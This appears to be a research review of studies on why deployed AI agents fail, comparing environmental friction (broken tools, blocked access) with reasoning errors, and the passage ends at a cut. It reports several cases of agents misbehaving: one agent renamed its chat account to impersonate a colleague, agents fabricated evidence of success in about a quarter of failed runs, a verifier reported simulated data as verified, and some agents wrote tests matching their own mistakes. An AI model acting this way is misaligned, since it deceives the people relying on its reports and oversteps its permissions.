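# Do deployed AI agents fail mostly because of their environment or because of their reasoning?

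## What friction and reasoning failures are

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next call. Companies now run agents on tasks such as software repair, customer requests and data analysis, and many of those runs fail. Some fail because of friction, which is trouble in the agent's surroundings, such as a broken tool, a wrong record or a system that refuses access. Others are reasoning failures, in which the agent had what it needed, or could have got it, but judged, planned or interpreted wrongly. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to repair the agent's surroundings, such as a broken login, or improve the model so that it stops misreading pages.

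### The parts of a run

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, annotated failed runs of coding agents that work through a command line. In one short run, the agent had to build a website inside an existing repository, a folder tracked by the program git. At step 2, it ran a command to find the repository and move into it, but the command printed nothing. The agent assumed the command had worked, though it was still outside the repository, and wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. At step 23, it tried to save the work to git's history, and git returned an error because the folder was not a repository.

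The language model in that run was OpenAI's GPT-5. It ran in a harness called Terminus 2, which connects a model to a terminal. A harness is the software that supplies the model's context, runs its tool calls and determines when the run ends. Many engineers call it a "scaffold", and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) was written to clarify the usage. The environment is everything the agent acts on or through. In that run it consisted of the folders, the shell and git, but environments can also include websites, databases, accounts and permissions.

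The trajectory is the full record of a run, with each message, action and result in order. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, using the example of a flight-booking agent. The trajectory may end with the agent saying that the flight is booked, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Anthropic also points out that a test of an agent is a test of a model and a harness together. This matters when assigning blame, because a harness can fail while the model does nothing wrong.

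### Four groups of failure

Flaky tools break, time out or change while the agent is using them. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *How to Build Reliable AI Agent Systems for Production*, Angie Jones describes a browser agent that has filled in most of a form when the page changes. The agent may submit an earlier step twice if it starts again, or skip a required field if it guesses where to resume.

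Failures caused by bad data are harder to notice. In another of Jones's examples, a customer asks a company's agent to change the shipping address on account 123. The support ticket contains a typo, so the agent updates account 132, and the customer database returns a success message. No error appears because the request was valid, even though it was for the wrong account.

A permission error occurs when a system blocks an action that the agent isn't authorized to take. Jones recommends giving an agent only the authority its task requires, such as the right to change the shipping address on account 123 once. If the customer then wants a new billing address too, the system will block the change even if the agent understands the request. Such limits are usually deliberate, so a permission error is not always a defect that should be fixed.

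An agent can make reasoning mistakes even when nothing in its environment blocks it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat and used them to rename its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent its question to a different colleague, with Alex's name on it, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. The chat worked, the permissions were if anything too generous, and the agent could have searched the directory for the right person.

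Researchers define friction differently when they count it. A narrow count includes only outside blockers: broken tools, unreachable services, and refused access. A broad count adds failures caused by missing information or the lack of a suitable tool. False data, like the ticket with the typo, doesn't fit either count well, because nothing blocked the agent and nothing was missing.

When bad data misleads an agent, the log often seems to show bad reasoning. It records the agent doing the wrong thing and the environment reporting success, so the true source can be hard to find. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) studied agents that answer questions through a chain of searches. They altered one fact in an otherwise relevant document, let the agent continue, and tested whether several diagnostic methods could identify the search where they had planted the fault. When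 the fault was at the second search, a language model reading the log identified it in 49% of 51 failed runs, even though the model had been given the correct answer. The models were small (GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5), and the test covered only where the fault lay, so it doesn't show how often reasoning is wrongly blamed. It does suggest that someone reading only the finished log could easily blame the writing of the answer and miss the altered document.

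Labelling rules can have the same effect. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), annotators judged the agent's thoughts and actions but never the environment's response. They also judged each step only on what the agent knew at the time, so they fairly did not fault an agent for trusting a plausible false record. But they could not label the false record as the error either, so if the agent made a mistake later, that counted as the first mistake of the run. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sorts 63 failed runs into four categories, all of which describe the agent's conduct: poor planning, faulty logic or mental arithmetic, giving up early, and repeating failed actions.

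Wang and colleagues found a starker case in Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of agents that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). In 26 of 58 runs by one team, a content filter at the model's provider cut off the agent in charge. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Each label in the collection has to name a responsible agent, and in 21 of the 25 runs it names an agent other than the one the filter cut off. Some of the named agents may well have made mistakes earlier, so some of the labels may be right, but a label that has to name a responsible agent could not have recorded the crash.

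### The practitioners' claim

People who deploy agents for a living tend to blame friction. In February, when OpenAI (2026) launched Frontier, a platform for running agents inside companies, it wrote that businesses are slowed by how they build and run their agents, not by "model intelligence". By its account, many agent applications fail for lack of context, because data is scattered across systems, permissions are complex and every integration becomes a one-off project. Introducing an interview with Suman Debnath of the infrastructure company Crusoe, the IEEE Computer Society also writes that the challenge is often "not model intelligence but engineering maturity". Anthony (2026), in *AI architecture gaps keep agents stuck in demo mode*, reports a similar view from Çetin Özbütün of Oracle, who points to gaps in security, uptime and patching. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up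 in AI agent deployments*, reports that getting agents into production at banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers often depended on cleaning up data, documenting processes and improving internal software.

The combined claim is that data, integration and permissions stop agents more often than the model does. OpenAI and Oracle both sell fixes for these problems, and Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or from the companies themselves. This calls for caution but doesn't refute the claim, because practitioners also see failures that researchers cannot. For example, a project that never gets access to the customer database produces no trajectories for researchers to annotate.

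The claim is also hard to test because much of it concerns stalled projects, which are different from failed runs. The practitioners and the annotators would both be right about a company that spent a year sorting out permissions and then found that most of its agent's failures in daily use were reasoning mistakes.

### Three rules for assigning a cause

When an agent meets an obstacle and the run then fails, whether friction caused the failure depends on what "caused" means. At least three meanings are in use.

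Under the presence rule, a failed run counts as friction if an obstacle appears anywhere in it. A script can apply this rule to very large numbers of runs by searching their logs for time-outs and refusals. However, the rule also counts obstacles that did no harm. Agents often hit errors and get past them. Zhao and colleagues found some visible error signal in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones.

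Applying the decisive-error rule means looking back over the whole trajectory for the mistake or event that settled the failure. In Zhang and colleagues' formal version, an agent's action at step *t* is a decisive error if the run failed but would have succeeded with a correct action at that step. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts.

Three expert annotators applied this definition to 184 runs by judgment rather than experiment: they read each log and decided whether a correct action would have saved the run. They were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels. Sometimes they had to open the websites an agent had visited to find out whether the information was missing (friction) or the agent had overlooked it (reasoning). The formal definition also covers only agents' actions, so a broken tool cannot count as the decisive error. Zhao and colleagues use a looser definition,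 in which the decisive error need not be the first to appear and an outside blocker can trigger it.

To apply the removal rule, somebody has to remove the obstacle and rerun the agent to see what would have happened without it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, argue that a cause inferred from a log is an "untested hypothesis" until a rerun confirms it. Their system edits the suspect message or plan, keeps everything before it, and lets the agents continue from that point. On two sets of general-assistant questions, it turned 18% and 28% of failed trials into successes. *CausalFlow* (2026) applies the same idea to individual steps. Both methods correct what the agents do, but repairing a tool and rerunning the agent would test for friction in a similar way.

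Agents vary from one attempt to the next, so a single successful rerun after a repair may be luck, and a careful experimenter would also rerun the case with nothing changed. Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each make the same failed run succeed. If fixing the tool and correcting the agent would each have worked, both count as causes under the removal rule, and the shares for friction and reasoning can add up to more than 100%.

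### The "sudo: not found" run

One trajectory that Zhao and colleagues print shows how much the results can differ between the rules. The agent, a Gemini model in a lightweight harness called MiniSWE, had to create a shared directory at `/srv/shared` and control who could use it. It began with `sudo mkdir -p /srv/shared`, in which `mkdir` creates the directory and `sudo` runs the command with an administrator's rights. The reply was "sudo: not found", which means only that the machine had no `sudo` program.

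At step 2 the agent tried `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research` and got the same message. The `&&` makes the shell run the second command only if the first succeeds, so by the time the message about `sudo` appeared, `mkdir` had succeeded and the directory existed. The agent nevertheless concluded that it lacked permission to create the directory.

The agent then tried `/tmp`, where the same thing happened, and again declared itself blocked. It finally built the directory under its home directory, set the group, owner and access rules, and checked the result. The check showed that the directory belonged to root, the administrator account, and sat in root's home directory. So the agent was already the administrator and had never needed `sudo`. It had put a correctly configured directory in the wrong place, and the run failed.

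By the presence rule this is friction. A program was missing, and the error message turns up in each of the first four steps.

Under the decisive-error rule, this is a reasoning failure. Zhao and colleagues place the error at the false assumption about access and class it as a "false premise", their term for acting on an unverified assumption, rather than an "environment blocker". The output of step 2 supports this classification because it contained evidence that the directory already existed.

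Under the removal rule, this failure probably counts as friction after all. With `sudo` installed, the opening command would have created the directory in the right place, and the agent's later work on the access rules suggests that it could have managed the rest. Nobody reran the case, so this is a guess. Even a successful rerun would not show that the agent was faultless, because the run would very likely also have succeeded if the agent had left `sudo` out of its commands.

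All three verdicts are consistent with the same log. Zhao and colleagues attribute 9.4% of failures to the environment, but they count only decisive errors, so the `sudo` run falls in the other 90.6%. If they counted every failed run that contains an obstacle, the `sudo` run would be an environment failure. Readers therefore need to know the counting rule to interpret a percentage for friction.

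## Failed runs read step by step

The most direct way to learn why agents fail is to read failed runs from start to finish and trace each failure to its source. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues did this for 1,184 runs by single coding agents, and Wang and colleagues did it for 95 runs by teams of agents. In both studies, friction accounted for between 8% and 9% of failures under the narrow count. In most of the other runs, the agents had the information they needed but misused it, lacked some knowledge or skill, or made something up.

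### Causes of 1,184 coding failures

Zhao and colleagues used tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work through a command line. Each task has a written instruction, a self-contained computer system and a set of tests. The tests check only the final state of the system, so an agent gets no credit for sensible steps along the way. The researchers collected runs by seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three harnesses. They discarded runs that ended abnormally, mostly because of problems with the infrastructure or the harness, and kept 89 tasks on which they could compare all 21 pairings of model and harness. In the remaining runs, the agents succeeded 610 times and failed 1,184 times.

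The runs contain more than 63,000 steps, so the researchers had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, draft the labels and cite its evidence. Two people then read each failed run independently, checked the evidence and settled the labels. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.78 and 0.94 depending on the label, and 0.83 for causes. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

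Each failed run has one cause, namely whatever triggered its decisive error:

| Group | Cause of the decisive error | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Misused available information (57.9%) | Acted on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| | Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misread output or an error message | 4.4% |
| | Carried on despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Acted before making basic checks | 3.7% |
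| Lacked knowledge or skill (32.8%) | Did not know the subject, tool or programming interface | 24.0% |
| | Chose a reasonable approach but could not carry it out | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | Met an outside blocker | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

The environment group includes a few "other" causes. Without them, friction accounts for 8.8%, or about 104 runs.

The share of these failures caused by reasoning depends on how one treats missing knowledge. Misusing information the agent already has is a reasoning failure. Not knowing a tool's options often seems like one too, since the agent could often have read the manual, but some gaps can't be filled with anything in the environment. Reasoning therefore accounts for between 57.9% of these failures, if no missing knowledge is counted, and 90.7%, if all of it is. Even the lower figure is more than six times the share for outside blockers.

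Misused information was also the largest group of failures in all 21 pairings of model and harness, ranging from 44% for Qwen3 Coder in OpenHands to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4 in Terminus 2.

### From the decisive error to the first visible sign

Zhao and colleagues marked three points in each failed run: the decisive error, the step after which they saw no successful correction (which they call "lock-in"), and the first visible sign of trouble. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12, and the first visible sign at about step 16.

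Agents usually had little time to correct themselves. The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step, although 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten. The researchers acknowledge that they judged lock-in in hindsight. They saw no recovery after that step, but they did not test whether recovery was possible.

The GPT-5 run in which the agent built a website outside its repository shows how an error can go unnoticed for a long time. Step 2 combined two commands. One searched for the hidden `.git` folder that marks a repository and stored the name of the folder containing it. The other, `cd`, was supposed to move the agent there. `cd` normally prints nothing when it works, so the lack of output looked like success.

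The search most likely found nothing. In that case, the first command stores a single dot, the shell's shorthand for the current folder, and `cd` leaves the agent where it is without raising an error. Nothing was broken, and running `pwd`, which prints the current folder, would have shown the agent that it hadn't moved.

At step 6, the agent tried to create a branch in git and started building. The researchers place lock-in here because the agent never questioned its location again. Their printed log shows no output from git at this step, although git normally reports an error outside a repository. The printed version may omit the message. But if Terminus 2, the harness, never passed the message to the agent, it contributed to what looks like a pure misjudgment. The agent wrote pages for another 16 steps without an error, and git reported the problem 21 steps after the decisive error.

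To test whether a second model could catch the mistake during a run, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening portions of 600 runs, half of them failures, and asked whether each run was already past lock-in. When it flagged a run, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught just 18.2% of the failures when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the main requirements.

Environment errors were much easier to spot than reasoning errors. Given only the task's name, the monitor caught 38% of the environment errors, 15% of the false assumptions and 3% of the ignored requirements. This may partly explain why people who run agents tend to blame the environment. A refused connection leaves a message in the log, but a forgotten requirement shows up only when someone compares the work with the instruction.

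The agents themselves have much the same difficulty. Rahman and colleagues found that when nothing had visibly broken, agents noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven.

### Recovery and fabricated success

Agents often make errors in runs that still succeed. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. That share depends on what counts as an error. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), which examines agents that search for and combine information, reports errors in 36.9% of successful runs. Rahman and colleagues' totals imply about 30%, but they use a stricter definition that counts only decisions that lead the agent away from any path to a solution.

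Successful and failed runs differed more in how agents responded to signs of trouble. Agents responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs, but only 37% of failed runs had such a response before lock-in. This gap probably overstates the difference in attentiveness. Successful runs never reach lock-in, so a response at any point counts, while in failed runs only responses before lock-in count. The first visible sign in failed runs often came after lock-in, so many of those agents may have had nothing to respond to while a response could still have helped.

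Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts took 12. After lock-in, agents stopped promptly in only 18% of failed runs. In another 24%, they noticed a problem but kept trying to fix the wrong thing, and these runs accounted for 39% of all steps wasted after lock-in. Other agents repeated an approach that had already failed or ran checks that could no longer change the outcome.

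In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success with invented evidence. Since 84% of this fabrication began at or after lock-in, it was mostly a consequence of failure rather than a cause. Someone who read only the end of such a run might blame dishonesty for a failure that began with a false assumption or a missing program. The benchmark's tests exposed these claims, but a company with no independent check might record the same runs as successes.

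The environment also affects how much harm a reasoning mistake does. Among runs with a mistake, Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved 72% of software-engineering tasks but only 19% of computer-use tasks. They attribute the gap to feedback, because tests in software engineering reveal mistakes and confirm repairs. They treat the comparison as tentative, and the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways. Still, if feedback explains even part of the gap, better tests would prevent some failures that researchers attribute entirely to reasoning when they count causes.

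### Origins of 95 failures in teams of agents

Wang and colleagues looked for the origin of each failure, meaning the earliest fault whose consequences reached the end of the run. The origin can come before the decisive error. For example, if a team writes a wrong fact into its plan and acts on it ten steps later, the origin is the step where it wrote the fact, but an annotator may well mark the later action as the decisive error.

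Of the 95 runs, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection in which teams of agents answer questions by searching websites, reading files and running code. The other seven came from a second public collection. Claude read every run in full and filled out a 38-field form for each, citing a step or line wherever the form asked for a location.

The most common origin of failure, in 40 of the 95 runs (42%), was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. Another 25 runs (26%) began with a fabrication, in which an agent asserted a fact or search result it had never obtained, or claimed a check it had never done. In 10 runs, an agent misread or dropped something it had observed. Faulty handoffs between agents account for 8 runs and defective task descriptions for 4. Only 7 runs (7%) began with a fault in a tool or other interface, and 1 run (1%) with a fault in the external environment.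 These last two groups make up the narrow count of friction, 8 runs or 8.4%, which excludes the content-filter crashes that the researchers recorded separately.

Some of the other cases are borderline. In one type of fabrication, an agent passed a tool the placeholder text `YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY` instead of a real access key, and the tool reported success. It is fair to call this fabrication, since the agent could have admitted that it had no key. But if nobody had given it one, it also lacked access it needed, and the broad count of friction would include the run. That count would probably also include the four defective task descriptions, which would bring friction to about 13% even without the missing keys.

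Faults also began early in the Who&When runs, at a median of 18% of the way through, and typically became apparent after another two-thirds of the run had passed.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed. In 32 of those, the evidence was already there when the mistake was made. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 of the 68 runs. In 41, it appeared in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on regardless. In one of those 19, an agent responsible for verification noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

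Agents tried to correct themselves in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan, but no attempt fully removed the original error. When they made a new plan, they typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the error.

The sample contains only failures, so these numbers can't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general. Runs in which the agent noticed the contradiction and corrected itself would often have succeeded and so been left out. In most of these failures, though, the agent did have a warning that something was wrong.

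### Testing the agreement

The two studies examined different tasks and models, so their agreement on 8% to 9% gives that figure some support. But the closeness of 8.4% and 8.8% is partly luck. Wang and colleagues found eight cases in only 95 runs, which would be compatible with a true share of about 4% to 16% even if the sample were random. It wasn't random, because the researchers annotated as many batches as their budget allowed.

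Rahman and colleagues also put the median first mistake in terminal runs at step 7, but the match with Zhao and colleagues may simply reflect shared data. *CodeTracer* (2026), a project that annotates the steps of coding agents, supplied both those terminal runs and 71.4% of the runs that Zhao and colleagues used.

Most of the subcategories in their category for tools and the environment describe the agent's own conduct, such as assuming that a program is installed or working in the wrong folder. The category's 6.9% share of all mistakes is therefore not another low estimate of friction. It is also a share of individual mistakes, and one run can contain many.

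Rahman and colleagues also found no single decisive mistake in about 43% of failed runs, whereas Zhao and colleagues assigned a decisive error to every failure. Rahman and colleagues describe the 43% as failures that built up gradually. But they never judged the environment's responses, so this group may also include runs in which a sensible agent failed because of a broken tool. If many failures are gradual, choosing one cause for each could overstate or understate the environment's share.

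### Who did the labelling

Human annotators made the final decision on every label in the coding study, but both members of each pair worked from the same machine-written draft, which may explain some of their agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the draft. When Rahman and colleagues tested that model on terminal runs, it identified the exact first mistake only 24.6% of the time. A first mistake isn't quite the same as a decisive error, but the result suggests that the annotators may have had a lot to correct.

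The labels for the 95 team runs are less well supported. Wang and colleagues report no human agreement because a language model did all the annotation. The closest substitute is a comparison with the decisive steps that Zhang and colleagues marked by hand. The two sets of labels match exactly in 40 of 88 runs and fall within one step of each other in 52. Perfect agreement was unlikely, since an origin can precede a decisive error. But this comparison tests only where the fault occurred, and the 8.4% depends on the type of fault. Wang and colleagues say that the type was the hardest part to label and that a human check might well change some of the answers.

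In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested language models on 55 agent failures in which researchers had not planted an error. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found the faulty step in 54.5% of them. Neither model labelled the team runs, so the figure doesn't apply directly to those labels, but it suggests that a model's account of a failure needs checking.

### Sandboxed tasks and older models

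The choice of tasks probably affects the share of failures attributed to friction more than labelling errors do. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), which presents version 2.0 of the benchmark, explains that every task has its own environment, a human-written solution and thorough tests. A working solution is good evidence that the environment permits success, so the designers had removed most of the friction before any agent started.

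Who&When also lacks many of the obstacles that deployed agents face. Zhang and colleagues built it mainly to capture agents' mistakes, and in 92 of the runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, no action touched a shared or third-party system. No failure began with a missing approval or a company policy, because no people took part in the runs. An agent inside a company has to deal with expired logins, conflicting records and colleagues who must approve its requests, so the 8% to 9% probably understates how much trouble its environment causes.

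The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The automatically assembled teams in Who&When used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues started collecting runs in May 2025, and their agents succeeded in only 19% to 45% of runs, depending on the pairing. Rahman and colleagues list a success rate of 81.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The two sets of tasks may differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the improvement is large.

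Better models can raise friction's share of failures even if no tool gets worse. In the 2025 data, about 66 of every 100 runs failed, roughly 6 of them because of an outside blocker. If a newer model failed 18 runs in 100 and the same 6 blockers remained, friction would account for a third of failures instead of about a tenth. The real increase should be smaller, because a better model would presumably also work around some of the blockers.

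Newer models still disregard available evidence. *LEAF* (2026) gave agents robot tasks with hidden causes of failure and examined the false claims of success by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5. In 69% of those claims, the agent had noticed something unusual but explained it away as normal. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 93% of runs when told the hidden cause, so the main obstacle was working out what had gone wrong.

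*RoboQuest* (2026) also tested recent models on robot tasks and found that they could reliably perform the physical actions once they had the hidden information. It sorts failures by their first unrepaired error into missing evidence, wrong decisions, disturbed scenes and failed actions. "Missing evidence" covers cases in which the agent stopped without opening a hiding place or weighing a parcel. If the agent could have looked, that is a reasoning mistake, not friction. None of the four categories covers outside blockers, so these results cannot change the estimate of 8% to 9%.

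In *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, a less formal report on command-line work from the AI company Turing, Park (2026) writes that agents increasingly fail the company's hardest tasks for the benchmark's new version by solving the wrong problem. They then write a test based on the same misunderstanding, see it pass and declare the work finished. This is a company's account of tasks chosen for their difficulty, so it is weak evidence of how common the pattern is. But the same kind of failure dominated the runs from 2025, and it occurs here in agents that have become much better at carrying out the work.

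## How failure categories change the answer

Friction's share of failures depends on which categories annotators could choose from and which of those a reader counts as friction. The 8% to 9% from the terminal and team runs is a narrow count. The table of causes in *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives either 11% or 26% overall, and either 3% or 41% for customer service, depending on which causes count as friction, even though the labels stay the same.

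### One label for each of 170 runs

Barke and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, collected 170 failed runs from four sources. The first 39 are the failures among 115 retail tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, in which an agent built on GPT-4o handled orders and returns for an online shop and a second language model played the customers. Another 42 come from Flash, which works through troubleshooting guides for recurring incidents in live cloud services. In 44 more, a team of agents called Magentic-One browsed websites and read files to answer questions. The other 45 are a mixed sample from two public collections and include software development, mathematics and web questions.

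Annotators marked every point in each run where the agent failed to make progress. They then picked the critical failure, the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent never recovered, and assigned it exactly one of nine categories. This is a form of the decisive-error rule, so the count excludes obstacles that the agent overcame.

Two analyses of the same web run reached different conclusions about why it failed. A browsing agent could not access a PDF it needed. Annotators for Who&When, the collection that supplied the run, placed the failure there, at step 3, and blamed the agent's inability to reach the documents. Barke and colleagues point out that the agent in charge then gave the job to a file-reading agent, which did download the PDF. They class the failure as invented information because, at step 33, the file-reading agent tried to open a file at a path that did not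 exist, and the run never recovered.

Two of the nine categories make up the narrow count of friction. "System failure" covers connection problems, such as an unreachable service. "Guardrails triggered" covers safety filters and website restrictions, such as logins, paywalls and CAPTCHAs. In an example from Barke and colleagues, a site's bot detection blocks an agent from reading a pricing page. The agent tries review sites and old copies of the page, finds no current prices and tells the user so. The checklist for doubtful cases includes whether the plan would have worked without the block. This partly applies the removal rule, although nobody reran the agents to check.

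The broad count adds two more categories, one for runs that lacked information the agent needed and one for requests that no available tool could carry out. In one run of the second kind, the browsing agent had to take a snapshot from a YouTube video but had no tool for doing so. The missing tool was friction, but the team showed poor judgment by sending the browsing agent to do the same job six times.

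### Recounting the table

Barke and colleagues give percentages for each source, which convert to whole numbers of runs. The percentages for the mixed sample add up to 97.7%, so one of its 45 runs has no category.

| Cause of the critical failure | Retail | Cloud incidents | Web and files | Mixed | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread a tool's output | 8 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 52 |
| Did not follow instructions or plan | 8 | 10 | 8 | 15 | 41 |
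| Invented information | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 17 |
| Misunderstood the goal | 6 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Made a malformed tool call | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lacked information | 13 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Lacked a suitable tool | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Met blocked access | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Met a system failure | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| No category | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | 39 | 42 | 44 | 45 | 170 |
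| **Friction, narrow count** | 1 (3%) | 6 (14%) | 10 (23%) | 1 (2%) | 18 (11%) |
| **Friction, broad count** | 16 (41%) | 14 (33%) | 13 (30%) | 2 (4%) | 45 (26%) |

Reasoning failures outnumber friction in every column, even under the broad count. They account for 124 of the 170 runs (73%) and 23 of the 39 retail runs.

The overall figures depend a good deal on how many runs the researchers took from each source. Without the mixed sample, the narrow count rises to 14% and the broad count to 34%. The kind of friction also differs between columns. Retail agents mostly lacked information, cloud agents lacked information or lost connections, and web agents ran into blocks. A company that wants to predict its own agents' failures would learn more from the column closest to its work than from the total.

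There is another reason for caution about the web column. All 44 of its runs come from the set of 58 in which Wang and colleagues found 26 content-filter crashes. Only 14 runs from that set are missing, so at least 12 of the 44 must have crashed this way. But only 10 are labeled as blocked access or system failure, so the annotators put the critical failure in another category for at least two crashed runs. In one that Barke and colleagues describe, the agent in charge wrongly believed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned around it, and the filter stopped the run at step 51. They reasonably count this as invented information, but the filter would have ended the run whatever the agent believed.

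### Is missing information friction?

Most of the jump from 11% to 26% comes from the 21 runs in which the agent lacked information.

There is a good case for calling these runs friction. The checklist requires the missing item to be absent from everything the agent had seen (the user's words, the context and the tools' output), so better reasoning could not have supplied it. In Barke and colleagues' example, a retail customer wants a black lamp and the shop sells several, but the script for the simulated customer doesn't specify which one. The benchmark accepts only one of them, and the annotators hold the user responsible, not the agent.

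One argument for blaming the agent is that it can often ask for the missing information. A shop assistant who sends the wrong lamp without checking has made a mistake, and the retail agent could have checked too, because it was talking with its customer throughout. The checklist tends to support this view, since its last question for the category is whether the failure came from the agent's own conduct, either going ahead without the information or not asking for it when needed.

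*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) splits the category up. It uses "insufficient context" when the agent correctly reports that information is missing, and "context miss" when the information was there but the agent overlooked it. "Wrong context" includes cases where the agent goes ahead on an ambiguous request without asking. Barke and colleagues' single category would cover parts of "insufficient context" and "wrong context".

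The best test seems to be whether anyone could have told the agent what it needed to know. If the customer knew which lamp they wanted and the agent never asked, that is a reasoning failure. If nobody within reach knew, it is friction. The lamp run doesn't fit either category cleanly, because the simulated customer's script didn't specify a lamp. If asked, the customer might well have made up an answer, and the benchmark could still have marked it wrong. That looks more like a defect in the benchmark than a fault in the agent or its environment. The agent also changed the order too early, which locked it and prevented the customer from exchanging a backpack, so the run might have failed even with a better script.

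The table doesn't show how many of the 21 runs were like this. If none of them counts as friction, the total is 24 runs (14%), including 3 retail runs (8% of retail). If all of them count, the total rises to 26% and the retail figure to 41%. The 41% is an upper limit, because the retail agent always had somebody to ask. The cloud agents were following written guides and may have had less opportunity to ask, so there is a better case for counting their 8 runs as friction.

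### Schemes with no category for the environment

A researcher whose categories all describe the agent will never report friction, even if the runs contain a lot of it. Nearly all the categories in MAST, a widely used scheme for teams of agents, describe the agents. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built MAST for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by having six experts read 150 runs and group the failures they saw, without a prepared list of categories. This produced 14 failure modes, which OpenAI's o1 model then used to label 1,642 runs. The most common were repeating steps (15.7%), acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%) and disobeying the task specification (11.8%). The 14 percentages add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of all labels rather than of runs.

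None of the modes covers a broken tool, an unreachable service or refused access. Cemri and colleagues say they focused on problems that better system design, coordination and checking could reduce, and they don't claim to cover everything. Their tasks also gave the environment few chances to cause failures, because about 84% of the runs involved writing small programs or answering mathematics and exam questions.

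When the environment contributes to a failure, MAST still records how the agents behaved. In one printed run, an agent managing a phone app has the required username format but doesn't pass it to its supervisor, and the logins keep failing. MAST labels this "information withholding", which is fair because the agent had the answer. But if no agent had held valid credentials, an annotator would still have had to choose a label about conduct or leave the obstacle out. MAST also counts failing to ask for clarification (6.8%) against the agent, whereas Barke and colleagues would classify some of those runs under missing information.

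MAST's largest group, "system design issues", has 44% of the labels and includes failures such as repeating steps and ignoring instructions. Cemri and colleagues trace many of these to the way people set up the team of agents. Using the same model, they improved the success rate of ChatDev, a simulated software company, by 9.4% with clearer roles and by 15.6% with an added check. This is evidence that the harness matters, but it is weak evidence about tools, data or access. Despite its name, the group therefore gives little support to the practitioners who blame friction.

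Barke and colleagues provide a rough measure of what MAST leaves out. They ran their own automated labeller on 1,022 runs from MAST's collection, and it gave 7.6% of them a label that MAST lacks: a malformed tool call, a missing tool, blocked access or a system failure. The agent itself causes malformed calls, so friction would account for less than 7.6%. Nobody checked these labels by hand, but they suggest that the missing categories would have held a small share of runs.

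The gap matters more when people apply the scheme to work with live systems. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applies MAST to 310 runs in which agents investigated outages and other incidents in computer systems. Agents built on one of the models, Kimi-K2, often abandoned the incident after a minor tool error and started debugging their own scripts. MAST labels this "task derailment", and the label appears in about a quarter of that model's failed runs. The label is accurate, and a better agent would have carried on. But it doesn't record that a tool error came first, so these results can't show how often tool errors lead to failure.

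The same study also shows that such labels are not causes. Failed runs averaged 2.6 to 5.3 labels each, depending on the model, and more than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs contained repeated steps. Repeating a step can be correct, such as when an agent checks a reading again to see whether a service has recovered.

In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues sort failures from about 10,000 runs into three categories: problems with actions and plans, with monitoring, and with judging the outcome. They map each type of failure to a skill the agent lacks and conclude that recurring failures come from poor capabilities. It is hard to see how these categories could have led to any other conclusion. One of their four benchmarks is τ²-bench, the successor to the retail benchmark on which Barke and colleagues' categories give a broad count of 41%. *TRACE* may be right about most of its runs,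 but the number of runs doesn't make it evidence against friction.

### Schemes that do include the environment

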